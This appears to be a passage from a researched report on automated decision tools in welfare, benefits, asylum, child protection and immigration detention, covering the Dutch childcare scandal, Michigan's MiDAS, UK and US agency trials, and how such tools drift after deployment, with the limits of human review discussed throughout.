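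### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

Working parents in the Netherlands can claim a benefit that covers part of their childcare costs. From 2013, the tax authority's benefits office used a self-learning model to score applications by the risk that they were incorrect, and officials checked the highest-scoring ones by hand. Amnesty International found in *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) that these officials received no information about why an application had a high score. They could ask the parent for documents but could not tell whether these resolved whatever had raised the score.

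If an official did find a fault, strict rules made the consequences disproportionate. Suppose childcare costs 12,000 euros a year, of which the benefit covers 10,000 and the parent pays 2,000. If she could prove only 1,500 euros of her payments, the office could reclaim all 10,000. If the rules had instead scaled the benefit to the 11,500 euros she could account for, the office would have reclaimed about 417 euros. More accurate checking would not have protected her, because the official was right that 500 euros were unaccounted for.

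The Council of State, the highest court for such cases, accepted this reading of the law for years and abandoned it only in October 2019. Until then, officials who thought a demand excessive had little legal power to reduce it. The court could have stopped the harm earlier, because it repeatedly saw the consequences and had the authority to interpret the law differently.

Some of the best-documented harm began with an anti-fraud team rather than the model. The team investigated childminding agencies and stopped payments to all of an agency's clients at once. In 2017, the National Ombudsman criticised the treatment of 232 families in one such investigation and recommended compensation. In March that year, one of the benefits office's own legal advisers had written in a memo that the office had acted wrongly in the same case and should compensate the parents. Managers did not follow the advice.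 Unlike an official with a single flagged file, they could have reopened the whole group of cases at that point.

A parliamentary committee concluded in *Unprecedented Injustice* (2020) that the treatment of parents had violated fundamental principles of the rule of law. It criticised ministers and the tax authority, but also parliament for passing the law and the administrative courts for upholding its harsh application. The government resigned the following month.

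The Dutch data protection authority made the most specific findings on nationality. It reported in 2020 that one of the risk model's indicators from March 2016 to October 2018 was whether an applicant was Dutch. The benefits office had also used nationality when searching for organised fraud, and had kept records of Dutch citizens' second nationalities that it no longer needed. The authority found the processing unlawful and discriminatory, and fined the tax authority 2.75 million euros in 2021.

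The authority did not need to estimate how many parents the indicator affected in order to find discrimination. Removing the indicator might have changed few scores if other facts in the model, such as income, were related to nationality. Removing it would also have left the all-or-nothing rule in place for everyone the model still selected. An official who did not know why a file had a high score could hardly notice that nationality had contributed to it.

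### Fraud findings in Michigan

Michigan's unemployment insurance agency started using MiDAS, the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System, in October 2013. The system compared claimants' reports with employers' records and could turn a mismatch into a finding of fraud. Northern Express describes a claimant named Martin who had to report her part-time pay every week. Her employer paid her every two weeks, so she reported half of each payment for each week, but the employer reported what she had earned in each week. MiDAS found fraud without human review, and Martin took a year and a half to clear herself.

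Another kind of mismatch, similar to Robodebt's, arose because employers often reported wages by the quarter and the agency spread them evenly over the quarter's 13 weeks. If someone earned $650 a week for six weeks and was then laid off, averaging assigned $300 to each of the 13 weeks. The agency could then conclude that they had worked and hidden their wages during the seven weeks they claimed benefits for.

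State law set the penalty at four times the amount of the alleged fraud, and the state could take wages and tax refunds, according to material on the Maryland General Assembly's website. A person wrongly accused of a $2,000 fraud could therefore face a demand for $10,000 in repayment and penalties. MiDAS also reopened claims from as far back as 2007, according to Government Technology, and claimants were unlikely to have kept records that old.

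Michigan's unemployment agency stopped making fraud findings by computer alone in August 2015 and later reviewed its old cases. The Michigan Talent Investment Agency's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017) gives the results of that review for people who had not appealed.

| How the agency made the finding | Findings reviewed | Share reversed |
|---|---|---|
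| Computer alone | 40,195 | 85% |
| Computer, then referral to an investigator | 22,589 | 44% |

Many accounts give an error rate of 93% instead. That figure comes from an earlier partial review, in which the state found no fraud in 20,965 of 22,427 cases, according to Michigan Building Trades' *Enhanced state reviews take second look at false unemployment claims* (2017). The final figures are the better estimate for the whole period.

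The agency says that in most reversed cases, people had received benefits they were not entitled to but had not intended to commit fraud. The percentages therefore measure wrong accusations of fraud rather than errors in calculating benefits. The agency was also reviewing its own work, though it had little reason to exaggerate its mistakes.

The comparison doesn't establish that investigators halved the error rate, because the same reversal rate is compatible with both useless review and very good review. The agency did not refer cases at random, so investigators may have received stronger ones. If 44% of the referred cases were false to begin with, investigators may have corrected nothing. The figures also leave out anyone an investigator cleared, because the review covered only people the agency had penalised. Suppose instead that 85 of every 100 referred cases were false and that investigators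 upheld all 15 true ones. For 44% of the remaining findings to be false, about 12 false ones must have survived, so investigators would have cleared the other 73.

The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017) reports that the agency had reviewed 14,454 fraud findings that had some staff involvement and reversed 47.5% of them. The agency attributes 72% of these reversals to the averaging of quarterly wages, a practice that the US Department of Labor later disallowed. In another 15% of the reversals, the agency reached the claimant and obtained new information.

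An investigator could have prevented most of these false findings by obtaining weekly wage records before accusing anyone. But no investigator handled the claims that the computer decided alone. In the other cases, the agency let investigators rely on the average, and employers were often slow to provide a weekly breakdown. Judging by the 15%, speaking to the claimant first would have been a simpler remedy.

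Appeals came too late and reached too few people. The agency counted 4,955 fraud cases resolved through appeals and 62,784 in which people had not appealed, so only about 7% of the total went through appeals. This supports Green's objection to relying on reviews that people must request.

In *Bauserman v Unemployment Insurance Agency* (2022), the Michigan Supreme Court held that claimants could seek damages from the state for taking their property without due process. According to the University of Michigan's Ford School (2024), the state settled for $20 million after those affected had waited nearly nine years. The settlement was separate from the more than $20.8 million that the agency was already refunding in 2017.

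### Faults beyond the software

Better programming would have prevented some of the harm in each case, but not most of it.

| | Robodebt | Dutch childcare benefit | MiDAS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software | Sometimes deleted declared income or counted earnings twice when employers' names did not match | Gave officials a score without reasons | Could not tell different pay periods from concealed income |
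| Law and policy | Averaging without legal authority, and recipients had to disprove the debt | Full repayment for small faults, and nationality as a risk indicator | Averaging of quarterly wages, and a fourfold penalty |
| Management | Savings that depended on removing staff, and legal advice left in draft | Suspicion of whole groups, and an unheeded internal memo | Fraud findings without staff, and old claims reopened in bulk |

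The boundaries are not exact, because software often carries out a policy that somebody chose. Robodebt would still have raised unlawful debts if its website had never failed, since the department had specified the averaging. Officials also chose the Dutch model's nationality indicator, though it took effect through a score. The distinction matters for choosing a remedy, because a programmer can stop the system from counting an employer twice, but only a rule change would have spared a parent who really was missing 500 euros of receipts.

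Michigan responded with a law, signed by the governor in January 2017, that bans fraud findings without human verification (Associated Press, 2017). The law would have kept the 40,195 computer-only findings from being issued without human review, but it would not have prevented the findings that staff made from averaged wages. Its verification requirement is also weaker than the requirement in data protection law that a reviewer's involvement be meaningful.

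Many of the 57 recommendations made by the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) would help warnings reach somebody who can change the system. None is a general requirement that an official approve every automated decision. The Royal Commission recommended that departments consult frontline staff when designing a programme, and that managers respond to what staff report. Lawyers would have to finalise draft advice within three months, or the department would have to record why they had not. First-level tribunal decisions with wider legal consequences would be published and sent to senior officials. The Royal Commission also wanted independent experts to be able to examine the business rules and algorithms, and asked the government to consider a public body to audit automated decisions. An outside expert could have found the fault in Robodebt in an afternoon, using its formula and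 one casual worker's payslips.

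## Agency trials of tools that select cases, summarise files and draft decisions

Robodebt applied one faulty formula to everyone. Agencies are now testing tools that choose which cases staff open, summarise long files or draft decisions. These tools make different mistakes in different cases, and they can hide the evidence of a mistake from the person who is supposed to find it.

A selection tool determines which cases people review, so nobody checks for errors in the cases it passes over. A summary determines what the reviewer reads, which is how the reviewer missed the letter on page 22 of Ana's file. A draft gives the reviewer reasons for a decision before they have formed their own. They may then check only whether those reasons are acceptable, without considering whether there are better reasons for a different decision.

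### Choosing Universal Credit claims for review

The UK's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) set up Targeted Case Reviews in 2022 to find mistakes and fraud in Universal Credit, the main benefit for working-age people on low incomes. Staff from the department and a contractor had reviewed more than a million claims by March 2025, according to the DWP's *Targeted Case Review Management Information* (2025). In 2026 the department confirmed that it was testing a machine learning model to help choose which claims to review.

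The department says that a member of its staff will always decide what happens to a selected case, as IBTimes UK's *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews* reports. The model does not decide whether someone receives the benefit, has a payment changed or loses the claim. But the department's assurance covers only what happens after selection, so someone whose claim is correct must still go through the review before an official can conclude that nothing was wrong.

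A review can be a heavy burden for claimants. They have 14 days to produce evidence, some of it years old, and may lose the benefit if they don't, according to Polish Express' *Inwazyjne kontrole osób na zasiłkach i emerytów*. Bennett, Meers and Tomlinson (2026) interviewed 22 reviewed claimants for *Fraud and Fair Process in Benefits Administration*, which they describe as the first empirical study of the scheme. Meers told the press that most people under review will turn out to have been paid correctly, but only after weeks of stress.

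The Administrative Fairness Lab, the research group Meers was speaking for, says that only 21% of reviews find a payment error. The National Audit Office's *Tackling benefit overpayments due to fraud and error* (2025) similarly found that 20% of the claims reviewed in 2024–25 were incorrect, fewer than the DWP had expected. Child Poverty Action Group's *DWP's Targeted Case Review* gives the department's original assumption as about 30%.

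Whether 21% is a poor result depends on how often reviewers would find errors in claims chosen at random. If 10% of all claims contained an error, the current selection would be about twice as effective as random choice, but if 20% did, it would be barely better. The DWP estimates that it overpaid 9.7% of Universal Credit spending in 2024–25, but that figure can't be used for this comparison because it is a share of money, not of claims.

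The yield also does not measure errors in unselected claims. Suppose that 1,000 of 10,000 claims contain errors, and a model selects 1,000 claims, of which 300 contain errors. Reviewers would find three times as many incorrect claims as they would among 1,000 chosen at random, but another 700 would go unreviewed. These could include every claim with a type of error that the model had not learned to recognise.

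Another DWP model scores applications for Universal Credit advances. Trendall (2026), in *What is the cost of DWP’s UC anti-fraud algorithm?*, reports that the department launched it in 2021 and still uses it. Computer Weekly's *DWP ‘fairness analysis’ reveals bias in AI fraud detection system* reports that an earlier internal analysis, from February 2024, found statistically significant disparities by age, disability, marital status and nationality, both in whom the model referred and in the outcomes. The analysis did not examine race, sex or religion. The department blacked out which groups fared worse, but the Administrative Fairness Lab says earlier DWP tools disproportionately flagged older people, disabled people and claimants from outside the UK.

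The DWP saw no immediate concern about unfair treatment. It said it had expected some disparities because disabled people and those aged 25 or over tend to receive higher payments. It also pointed out that a person always makes the decision. Higher payments could justify some difference in referrals, but having a person decide does not address the disparity, because an official looking at one selected claim cannot see that the model picks one group more often.

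Referral rates alone would not settle the matter either, since one group may have more errors. Comparing how often reviews find an error in each group would help. If reviews found one for 30% of the UK nationals the model flagged but only 15% of the foreign nationals it flagged, the department would be investigating foreign nationals on weaker grounds. Outsiders will struggle to make such comparisons for the new model unless the DWP publishes the results, because it intends to keep some of the selection criteria confidential.

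### Checking food assistance before payment

US states have a strong financial reason to look for errors in the Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program (SNAP), which helps about 36 million people buy food. The federal government has always paid for the benefits themselves. According to Jefferson Public Radio's *How a high error rate in SNAP food aid could impact Oregon* (2026), states with payment error rates of 6% or more will begin to pay a share from October 2027. The share is 5% of benefits for error rates from 6% to 8%, 10% for rates from 8% to 10%, and 15% above that. States with the highest rates get extra time before they have to pay.

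These steps make small improvements very valuable. A state that distributes $1 billion a year and cuts its error rate from 8.1% to 7.9% saves $50 million by correcting $2 million of payments. The national error rate was 10.6% in the 2025 fiscal year. CBS News' *The Trump administration says the food stamp program is rife with fraud* notes that this figure combines overpayments and underpayments, most of them unintentional.

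Michigan's tool reads SNAP case files before the state pays benefits. In March 2026 David Knezek, the health department's chief operating officer, told state senators that his staff could review only a small number of cases by hand. With the tool, the department would scan every case and send staff to those most likely to contain an error. States Newsroom's *Michigan’s use of AI to process SNAP applications draws concerns* (2026) reports that the tool runs on a Google AI platform and that eligibility staff remain responsible for all decisions. Checking cases early helps claimants because SNAP recipients must repay overpayments, even those caused by an agency's mistake.

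Few results have been published. Blake's *SNAP Benefits Face an AI Shift* reports that the tool carried out 17,500 reviews in three months and identified $150,000 in potential payment errors. Michigan has not disclosed how often the tool flags a correct case. The American Civil Liberties Union's Michigan branch has asked for evidence that it works, particularly on complicated applications and those from people who speak English as a second language (Michigan Public, *ACLU of Michigan questions use of AI in assessing SNAP payments*, 2026). Another Michigan system, MiDAS, produced tens of thousands of false fraud findings.

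Nevada uses software that scores benefit decisions each month by the likelihood of an error and the money at stake. *Nevada selects SAS to help reduce SNAP error rates with AI* (2026), published by the software's vendor, SAS, says that the state risked a $52 million penalty and that caseworkers found $130,000 in monthly overpayments after the first two months. SAS gives no figure for underpayments, although these also count towards the error rate. Nevada says that the system has caused no wrongful denials or delays. West Virginia has bought the same software, and Florida has set aside $4 million for its own tool. Axios' *States are embracing AI to help manage safety-net programs* (2026) reports advocates' warning that there is little evidence of safeguards.

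The federal measure also leaves out the error that harms applicants most. If a household is entitled to $300 a month and the state pays $400, the extra $100 counts towards the payment error rate. Wrongly refusing the household does not, because the federal government tracks wrongful refusals separately. A caseworker who responds to a doubtful flag by refusing the application therefore removes a risk to the state's budget. Even with staff making every decision, a state could meet its target this way while more eligible families went without food assistance.

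In 2026, Medicare, the US health insurance programme for older and disabled people, began a trial involving prior authorisation, in which the insurer decides before treatment whether it will pay. The trial's rules require clinicians to review denials. This directs human review to decisions where a mistake could deprive a patient of necessary care, though wrong approvals may go unnoticed. But a clinician could satisfy this requirement by confirming every denial. To show that the review protects patients, Medicare would have to record how many proposed denials clinicians reversed and how many of the denials they confirmed were wrong.

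### Summaries and searches of long files

The UK Home Office piloted a language model that summarises asylum interview transcripts, which can run to 50 pages or more, and a search assistant for its policy notes on asylum seekers' home countries. Its *Evaluation of AI trials in the asylum decision making process* (2025) compared staff who had each tool with staff who did not. The comparison for the summary tool covered 334 cases with the tool and 95 without, from two offices that were available to take part.

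On average, staff with a summary took 23 minutes (32%) less to review transcripts, which implies about 49 minutes instead of 72. The search assistant saved 37 minutes a case. Staff recorded these times themselves.

Technical specialists read every summary before the decision-makers saw it. They removed the 9% they judged inaccurate or incomplete, and staff handled those cases in the usual way. This was a sensible protection for the asylum seekers, but it meant the pilot could not show whether decision-makers would notice a bad summary. Without the specialists, an office that produced 1,000 summaries at the same standard would give decision-makers 90 faulty ones. If it kept the specialists, it would have to subtract their time from the 23 minutes saved.

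The Home Office found that a similar proportion of decisions passed its quality checks in both groups, and concluded that the tool had not affected quality. It did not report how many decisions it checked. Even if it had checked every recorded case and 80% had passed in each group, the margin of error on the difference would have been about nine percentage points either way. A moderate fall in quality could easily have gone undetected, even with the worst summaries already removed.

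Only 26 people answered the survey. Of these, 77% said that the summary helped them understand a case quickly, but only 42% thought it contained the right amount of information. The Home Office also reports that 23% of users, probably about six people, were not fully confident in the summaries. Some staff complained that the summaries did not show where in the transcript each point came from. The designers had left out these references to keep the pilot simple. Page references would let a reviewer check a stated fact in seconds, but would not reveal omissions.

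The Home Office looked for over-reliance by interviewing 11 users. None thought that the summary had influenced their decisions, but people are bad at noticing this kind of influence. The department also says that the tool does not replace any part of the process, but staff who read the transcript as before would have had less opportunity to save 23 minutes. The summary may have helped staff find their way around the transcript, or they may have skipped some pages. The Home Office could have distinguished the two by logging which pages they opened.

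Both tools are now in use. The search assistant was already available to all asylum decision-makers when Open Rights Group's *Automating the Hostile Environment* (2026) appeared in January. In April, the minister Alex Norris was asked about error rates and described the pilots and their case records (*Asylum*, 2026). The Home Office's evaluation had recommended fixing the known limitations, then carrying out a full evaluation after deployment.

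Some of the most useful information in a file takes judgment to recognise. For *The Promises and Perils of using LLMs for Effective Public Services*, Moon, Tamura and colleagues (2026) worked with a large Canadian child welfare agency that feared it was staying involved with some families for too long. They used service plans and casenotes. Caseworkers draw up a service plan with the family in the first month, setting objectives and the activities meant to achieve them. Casenotes record meetings, services and observations for as long as the case is open.

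Moon and colleagues first used BERTopic, a program that groups texts by subject, to find themes shared by the plans and the notes. Next, they had a language model, Llama 3.1, pick out the notes relevant to a plan's goals, and compared its choices with labels assigned by people. The model ran on local computers because the notes were sensitive. Finally, they used the model to identify which themes appeared in the notes it had labelled relevant and in those it had labelled irrelevant.

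Moon and colleagues concluded that the tools could help caseworkers by signalling progress or a departure from the plan. But the tools failed to detect developments that take social work training to interpret, and staff would have wanted help with those. One plan in the study aimed for a child to grow up with parents who handle conflict in a healthy way. A note about an anger management class is easy to match to that goal. A note that the child went quiet when her father came in might matter more, but it mentions neither anger nor the plan, so a caseworker who read only the notes a model had selected could miss it.

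The study tested the models on documents and did not measure how caseworkers decide when using them. It still shows why an average accuracy figure can mislead a manager, since a model may find most of the relevant notes but miss the ones that should change the decision.

### Drafts of unemployment appeal decisions

Nevada's employment agency hired Google to build a tool that drafts decisions on unemployment benefit appeals. A state employee called a referee hears each appeal by video. The software then compares the transcript with earlier cases and with state and federal law, and produces a recommended decision for the referee to verify, according to Route Fifty's *Nevada turns to AI to speed up unemployment appeals* (2025).

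The agency tested the tool on old appeals before launching it. Some drafts cited the wrong Nevada law, and the tool did not always gather information from all the documents. The agency's director told The Nevada Independent (*Nevada will use AI for unemployment appeals*) that it had fixed both faults, but that teaching the system to make accurate rulings was taking much longer than expected. The contract requires the tool to produce decisions that state workers judge correct nine times out of ten, though the state hopes for somewhat better. At that minimum, referees would have to find 100 wrong decisions in every 1,000 drafts.

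That figure depends on what the state workers count as correct. If they compare a draft with the original ruling, they assume the original was right. If they instead judge whether the draft seems right, they face the same temptation to agree as the referees will. A draft can also reach the right result by applying the wrong law, which matters because a court may later examine the reasons.

Officials' estimates of the time saved have shrunk. In 2024 they said the tool would do in five minutes work that took a referee three hours on average. They now say the referee's review adds 10 to 30 minutes, while a decision without the tool takes from 10 minutes to several hours. A simple appeal could therefore take longer with the tool than without it. The larger savings are in complicated appeals, but these also have the most documents to check the draft against, so a referee can save the most time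 there by skipping the check.

Nevada's referees have an advantage over Ana's caseworker. A referee who has heard the witnesses probably has a view of the case before the recommendation arrives, even without drafting anything. That makes it easier to notice a false account of the evidence, though perhaps not an outdated legal provision. A missed error may also be hard to undo because, as *Speed, Accuracy and Risk* (2024) points out, a Nevada district court may not substitute its own judgment for the referee's. That rule makes sense if the referee has weighed the evidence, but it would also protect findings that a language model wrote and a referee merely accepted.

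### What a trial would have to record

Most of these agencies have reported results in terms of time, money or staff opinion. Even the financial figures can be hard to interpret. The DWP credits its case reviews with expected savings of over £1 billion in the three years to March 2025. The National Audit Office gives £581 million for the same period, perhaps because the department included payments it expected to avoid later. Neither figure includes the burden of the reviews on claimants whose payments were correct.

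Agencies can choose to report how a tool affects the public. The National Audit Office's *DWP is innovating to improve services for customers and value for taxpayers* describes a model that warns caseworkers when child maintenance payments may be about to break down. The Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) estimates that the project keeps another 715 cases a month out of arrears, and also reports how much staff time it saves. The arrears figure reflects an effect on families, but its accuracy depends on the department's estimate of what would have happened without the model.

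The trials in this section would need different records, because each kind of tool hides its errors in a different place.

| Tool | What the agency has reported | What would show whether people catch its errors |
|---|---|---|
| Universal Credit selection | Savings, and the share of reviewed claims found incorrect | Errors in a random sample of unselected claims, and the share of flags that prove correct in each group |
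| Food assistance checks | Number of reviews, and dollars of potential errors or overpayments | False flags, underpayments corrected, and eligible households delayed or refused after a flag |
| Asylum summaries | Minutes saved, survey answers, and a sample of decisions checked | Decisions by staff who received faulty summaries, and whether they opened the transcript |
| Nevada appeal drafts | Minutes per draft, and a required success rate | The referee's view before seeing the draft, the draft itself, the final decision and an independent ruling on the same evidence |

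The asylum test would be easy to run on closed claims, though unsafe on live ones. The Home Office could have taken 30 of the faulty summaries its specialists had removed, mixed them with sound ones, and given them to staff who did not know which were which. If staff caught the fault in 18, the true detection rate would probably lie between about 40% and 80%. That range is wide, but the pilot gave no estimate.

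Nevada could ask referees to record a provisional result and a one-line reason at the end of each hearing, before reading the draft. If a referee had planned to allow an appeal but dismissed it after reading a draft dismissal, the agency could send the evidence to a second referee who had seen neither the draft nor the first ruling. Doing the same with a random sample of the other appeals would show how often the referee and the draft were both wrong.

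Review time would be a more useful measure if it were recorded separately for sound and faulty drafts. If referees spend ten minutes on both kinds, they are probably not noticing the difference. Longer reviews of faulty drafts would reduce the average time saved, but would suggest that referees are noticing the faults.

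## How risks arise after deployment

A trial tests one version of a tool on the cases and staff of one period. Drift is a later change in the data, in the relationships the model learned from them, or in how the agency uses the system, and it makes the trial's results a poor guide to how the tool now performs. Drift may result from changes in the population or its records, the effect of the tool's own decisions on the data, managers' choices, or changes in the reviewers. Detecting these changes requires different checks, because monitoring the data would not reveal that managers had moved a cut-off, and a log of cut-offs would not reveal that staff had stopped reading the files.

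### Changes in the population and the records

Suppose the model behind Ana's risk score was trained on claims made when the economy was strong. In a recession, more people with short and irregular hours apply. The mix of claims is now different, although each pattern in them may still mean what it did before. Engineers call this data drift. If many employers then start paying two months' wages together, as Ana's did, a jump in the register stops being a useful sign of misreported income. Engineers call this concept drift, because the relation between the data and the outcome has changed. Honest claimants get higher risk scores even though nobody has changed the software.

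The records a tool uses can also change without any change in the people they describe. *Frequently-Asked Questions* (2019), by the Allegheny County Department of Human Services, gives examples from the risk score that the county's child protection hotline has used since 2016. When the grouping of behavioural health diagnoses changed, some of the model's variables became much more or less common than in its training data. The county's feeds of public benefits data also stopped matching the historical data. Analysts had to spot such shifts manually, and the county later concluded that the tool should have had automatic detection from the start. The county dropped the benefits data and most of the behavioural health records from the tool's second version, which replaced the first in December 2018.

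### Wrong live scores in Allegheny County

A more serious fault affected the scores that call screeners saw. The program had to look up hundreds of facts about a family while the screener was still handling the report. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) explains that some of these searches wrongly returned a zero, so a parent with a long history could appear to have none. The errors mostly made scores too low, though most displayed scores were still right or nearly right. According to *Heterogeneity in Algorithm-Assisted Decision-Making* (Cheng and Chouldechova, 2022), the fault lasted until February 2019, two and a half years after launch, and the screeners did not know about it.

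De-Arteaga and colleagues report that the county found the fault some time after launch, but do not explain how. The county's list of technical lessons, which does not mention the fault, suggests why one like it could last. The first design had about 1,000 variables, many of them near copies with separate scripts, and it saved too few intermediate steps for staff to trace a calculation. Some scripts searched the tables of finished records while the facts of a new report were still in temporary tables. A search of the wrong table finds nothing and produces a zero, which looks the same as a clean history. According to Allegheny County DHS's *Developing Predictive Risk Models to Support Child Maltreatment Hotline Screening Decisions* (2019), missing data still produce a zero in the second version, but many categories have a separate marker for missing data.

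De-Arteaga and colleagues compared each displayed score with the one the model should have produced, to find out how far screeners had followed the faulty scores. They examined 11,802 reports that staff could choose whether to investigate. Reports that scored 18 or more for the risk of removal were labelled "mandatory", and screeners needed a supervisor's approval not to investigate them.

| Reports | Share investigated |
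|---|---|
| Displayed score of 11 to 15, correct score higher | Almost 60% |
| Displayed score of 11 to 15, correct score the same or lower | About 30% |
| All reports labelled mandatory | 66% |
| Reports labelled mandatory by mistake | 57% |

Screeners' decisions matched the correct scores better than the displayed ones. If screeners had followed only the displayed scores, the first two rows would have been about equal. The county investigated families who should have had the mandatory label about equally often whatever score appeared, even when the displayed removal score was more than 12 points too low.

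When a family's score was too high but outside the highest band, screeners treated the family much like those with correct scores. They were less likely to act on a mandatory label when it was mistaken than when it was correct, but the county still investigated more than half of the families who had the label by mistake. The correct scores for some of these families may have been just below the boundary, so it is unclear how many of the investigations the label caused.

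The screeners were well placed to correct this fault. They had heard the allegation, they could open the records that the program had failed to read, and many had learned the job before the tool existed. In a survey reported by the county, more than 60% of respondents said that they rarely or never searched further after seeing a high score, often because they had already searched. If that was their usual order of work, they formed a view of the family's history before seeing the faulty score. A fault in the model's weights would have been much harder to correct, because screeners could not have looked up the right weights in the records.

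Even a correctly calculated score can be wrong about a family, so De-Arteaga and colleagues looked at what happened after investigation. Among investigated families with displayed scores of 11 to 15, the agency opened a case for more than half of those whose correct scores were higher, compared with 15% of the others. The investigators had not seen the scores. This supports the screeners' choices, though there is no similar evidence about families the agency did not investigate.

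The screeners' success may also have helped hide the fault. They made up for bad scores case by case, probably thinking that the model had missed something, and the overall results gave managers little reason for alarm. De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest that staff might have spotted the fault if the display had shown the facts behind each score. They add that staff might instead have trusted the display and stopped opening the original records.

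### Decisions that shape the next model's data

Once an agency acts on a model's output, the model affects the records used to train its successor. In a hypothetical example, two towns each have 1,000 benefit claims, of which 100 are wrong. A model sends 300 randomly chosen claims from the first town for checking and 100 from the second. Officials find 30 wrong claims in the first town and 10 in the second. If the next model treats every unchecked claim as correct, it will estimate error rates of 3% in the first town and 1% in the second. It will then send three times as many claims from the first town for checking, which will produce the same misleading evidence again.

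Counting only the checked claims would give the true rate, 10% in both towns, because officials chose which claims to check at random within each town. If they had checked the claims with the highest scores, the checked claims would not have represented the rest. This is the selective labels problem again, except that the agency now builds the gap in its records into its next tool.

Decisions can also change the outcome itself. Computer scientists call a prediction performative when acting on it alters the events it is supposed to predict. They measure a model's error on the cases that arise once the model is in use:

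*L*(*m*) = the average of ℓ(*m*, *z*) over cases *z* drawn from *D*(*m*)

Here *m* is the model, *z* is a case with its recorded outcome, and ℓ is the size of the model's error on that case. *D*(*m*) is the mix of cases and outcomes that results when the agency uses *m*. In the formula, this mix depends on the model, whereas ordinary training treats it as fixed. A test on old records therefore cannot fully show how a new model will perform.

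Suppose that 1,000 children each have a 20% chance of serious harm if nobody visits them, and that a visit halves the risk. A model trained on records from before the visits began correctly predicts a 20% risk, so the agency visits them all. With the visits, 100 children are harmed, and the next model, trained on the new records, predicts 10%. If the agency visits only children whose predicted risk is above 15%, it stops visiting these families, and the number harmed rises back to 200. The second model's prediction would have stayed accurate if the visits had continued, but the agency stopped them because of that prediction. The agency needed to know the risk without a visit, which it can estimate only if it records which families were visited and has comparable families who were not.

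Allegheny County's tool predicts removal to foster care, which is open to this kind of feedback because removals partly depend on which families the agency visits. In the county's records from before the tool, 13% of children in investigated reports went into care within two years, compared with 5% of children in reports that screeners had closed, though screeners had presumably picked out many of the children at greater risk.

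The county showed the score only to screeners and their supervisors, which limited one way the score could influence the outcomes it predicts. In 2019 it planned to explore wider uses, including giving the score to investigative supervisors. If a score of 19 made them more willing to remove a child, the removal would later count as a correct prediction, and the tool would appear more accurate without being better at identifying danger.

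### Changes in workflow, thresholds and purpose

A tool can produce the same scores but have a different effect if staff start using it at a different point. In late 2017, Allegheny County's hotline was short of staff and had more calls than usual. Screeners began sorting reports into serious, possibly serious and probably not serious before they ran the score. Some reports they had sorted as probably not serious were later found to have high scores, sometimes after a week or two. Allegheny County DHS admits that frontline managers did not report the problem and that it was lucky to notice. The department then gave the hotline extra support and began tracking the time between a report and its first score.

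The county also changed a rule at about the time it introduced the tool. Staff had been required to make a preliminary visit before closing a report that involved a child under seven, but the new rule required this only for children under four. An evaluation by Stanford researchers later found that new reports about children whose cases screeners had closed did not become more common overall, but rose slightly among children aged four to six. The overall average would not have shown this rise, and an evaluator who did not know about the rule change might have attributed it to the score.

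Changes to thresholds and labels also affect comparisons over time. The second version of Allegheny County's tool stopped predicting new reports, added the current allegation at the screeners' request and introduced a default of not investigating some low-risk reports. Screeners who overrode the tool in 2017 were therefore rejecting different advice from those who overrode it in 2019. The same applies in Spain, where the 2025 revision of VioGén abolished the lowest risk level.

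US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) put a change in detention policy into effect by changing its software. ICE officers use a risk tool when they decide whether to hold someone during deportation proceedings. The tool could recommend detention or release, or refer the case to a supervisor. On 5 June 2017, ICE removed the option to recommend release. It also cut referrals to supervisors by two-thirds, so the tool recommended detention in more than nine out of ten cases. The Department of Homeland Security told reporters that the change brought the tool into line with a presidential order on immigration enforcement, according to Defense One (2018).

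Hausman (2025), in *Risk Assessment as Policy in Immigration Detention Decisions*, found that releases fell from about 10% of decisions just before that date to about 5% just after. Because the people arrested are unlikely to have changed so much overnight, the change to the software is the most plausible cause. Hausman cannot separate the effect of the missing recommendation from that of changes to the tool's flight-risk scores, and the data do not show which nationalities or racial groups were most affected.

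ICE officers could still release people, but they overrode recommendations to detain only slightly more often than before, and supervisors became more likely to overrule them when they did. Even before the change, officers had rejected well over half of the recommendations to release and almost none of those to detain. Bail judges reject recommendations to detain far more often than ICE officers do. Hausman suggests that officers may follow the tool more closely because, unlike judges, they answer to superiors.

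The override rate would have given almost no warning of this change. Human review of each case also offered little protection, because the officers and supervisors worked for the organisation that had changed the tool. Elected governments may adopt stricter detention policies, and officials have to follow lawful ones. However, *Disappearance of Discretionary Detention* points out that the law requires an individual decision in discretionary cases, which is hard to reconcile with a tool that never recommends release. Hausman proposes only that agencies make such changes as openly as they would change a written policy.

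### From support towards control

The detention tool served an enforcement agency from the beginning. In *Hybrid Algorithmic Governance in U.S. Welfare Administration*, Dedyaev (2026) asks whether systems meant to help people come to police them instead. Dedyaev used 52 documents to follow six US welfare systems. At two or three dates for each, Dedyaev coded how the system's actual function compared with its stated one, how well appeals worked, what legal status it had, where people reviewed it, how the agency measured success, and who bore the burden of a false positive.

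| System | Movement that Dedyaev reports |
|---|---|
| New York unemployment fraud detection | Towards control, as a crisis measure became permanent and appeals got harder |
| Michigan's MiDAS | Towards control, then partly back after court rulings and new legislation |
| Illinois assignment to Medicaid health plans | Towards control, as the state wrote the scheme into law and extended it to about 80% of recipients |
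| Los Angeles County homelessness prevention | None |
| Washington State support for young people leaving foster care | None |
| Allegheny County child protection score | None, though families still bear the cost of false positives |

Dedyaev argues that agencies can easily count money saved and fraud detected, but not crises that never happened. Budget pressure therefore favours control. New York's labour department publicly claimed to have prevented more than $36 billion of fraud, but could not document the figure when the state's auditor asked. In Los Angeles, a mistaken prediction gives somebody help they may not have needed, so the county pays for the error. The system also imposes no penalties, its score does not decide anything, and outside researchers evaluate it continuously.

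The study gives better evidence about design than about drift. Dedyaev finds that the division of error costs usually stayed the same after launch, so the contrast between Michigan and Los Angeles existed from the start. Dedyaev also chose each of the six cases to illustrate part of the theory, so they can't show how common drift is. One person did all the coding. The paper dates MiDAS to 2013 but elsewhere describes it as a product of the pandemic.

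Dedyaev also argues that reversing control costs far more than introducing it, and contrasts the single decision that started MiDAS's automated fraud findings with nine years of litigation and a $20 million settlement. But Michigan stopped making fraud findings by computer alone in August 2015, less than two years after they began. The nine years were how long people waited for compensation, a serious but separate failure.

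### Changes in the reviewers

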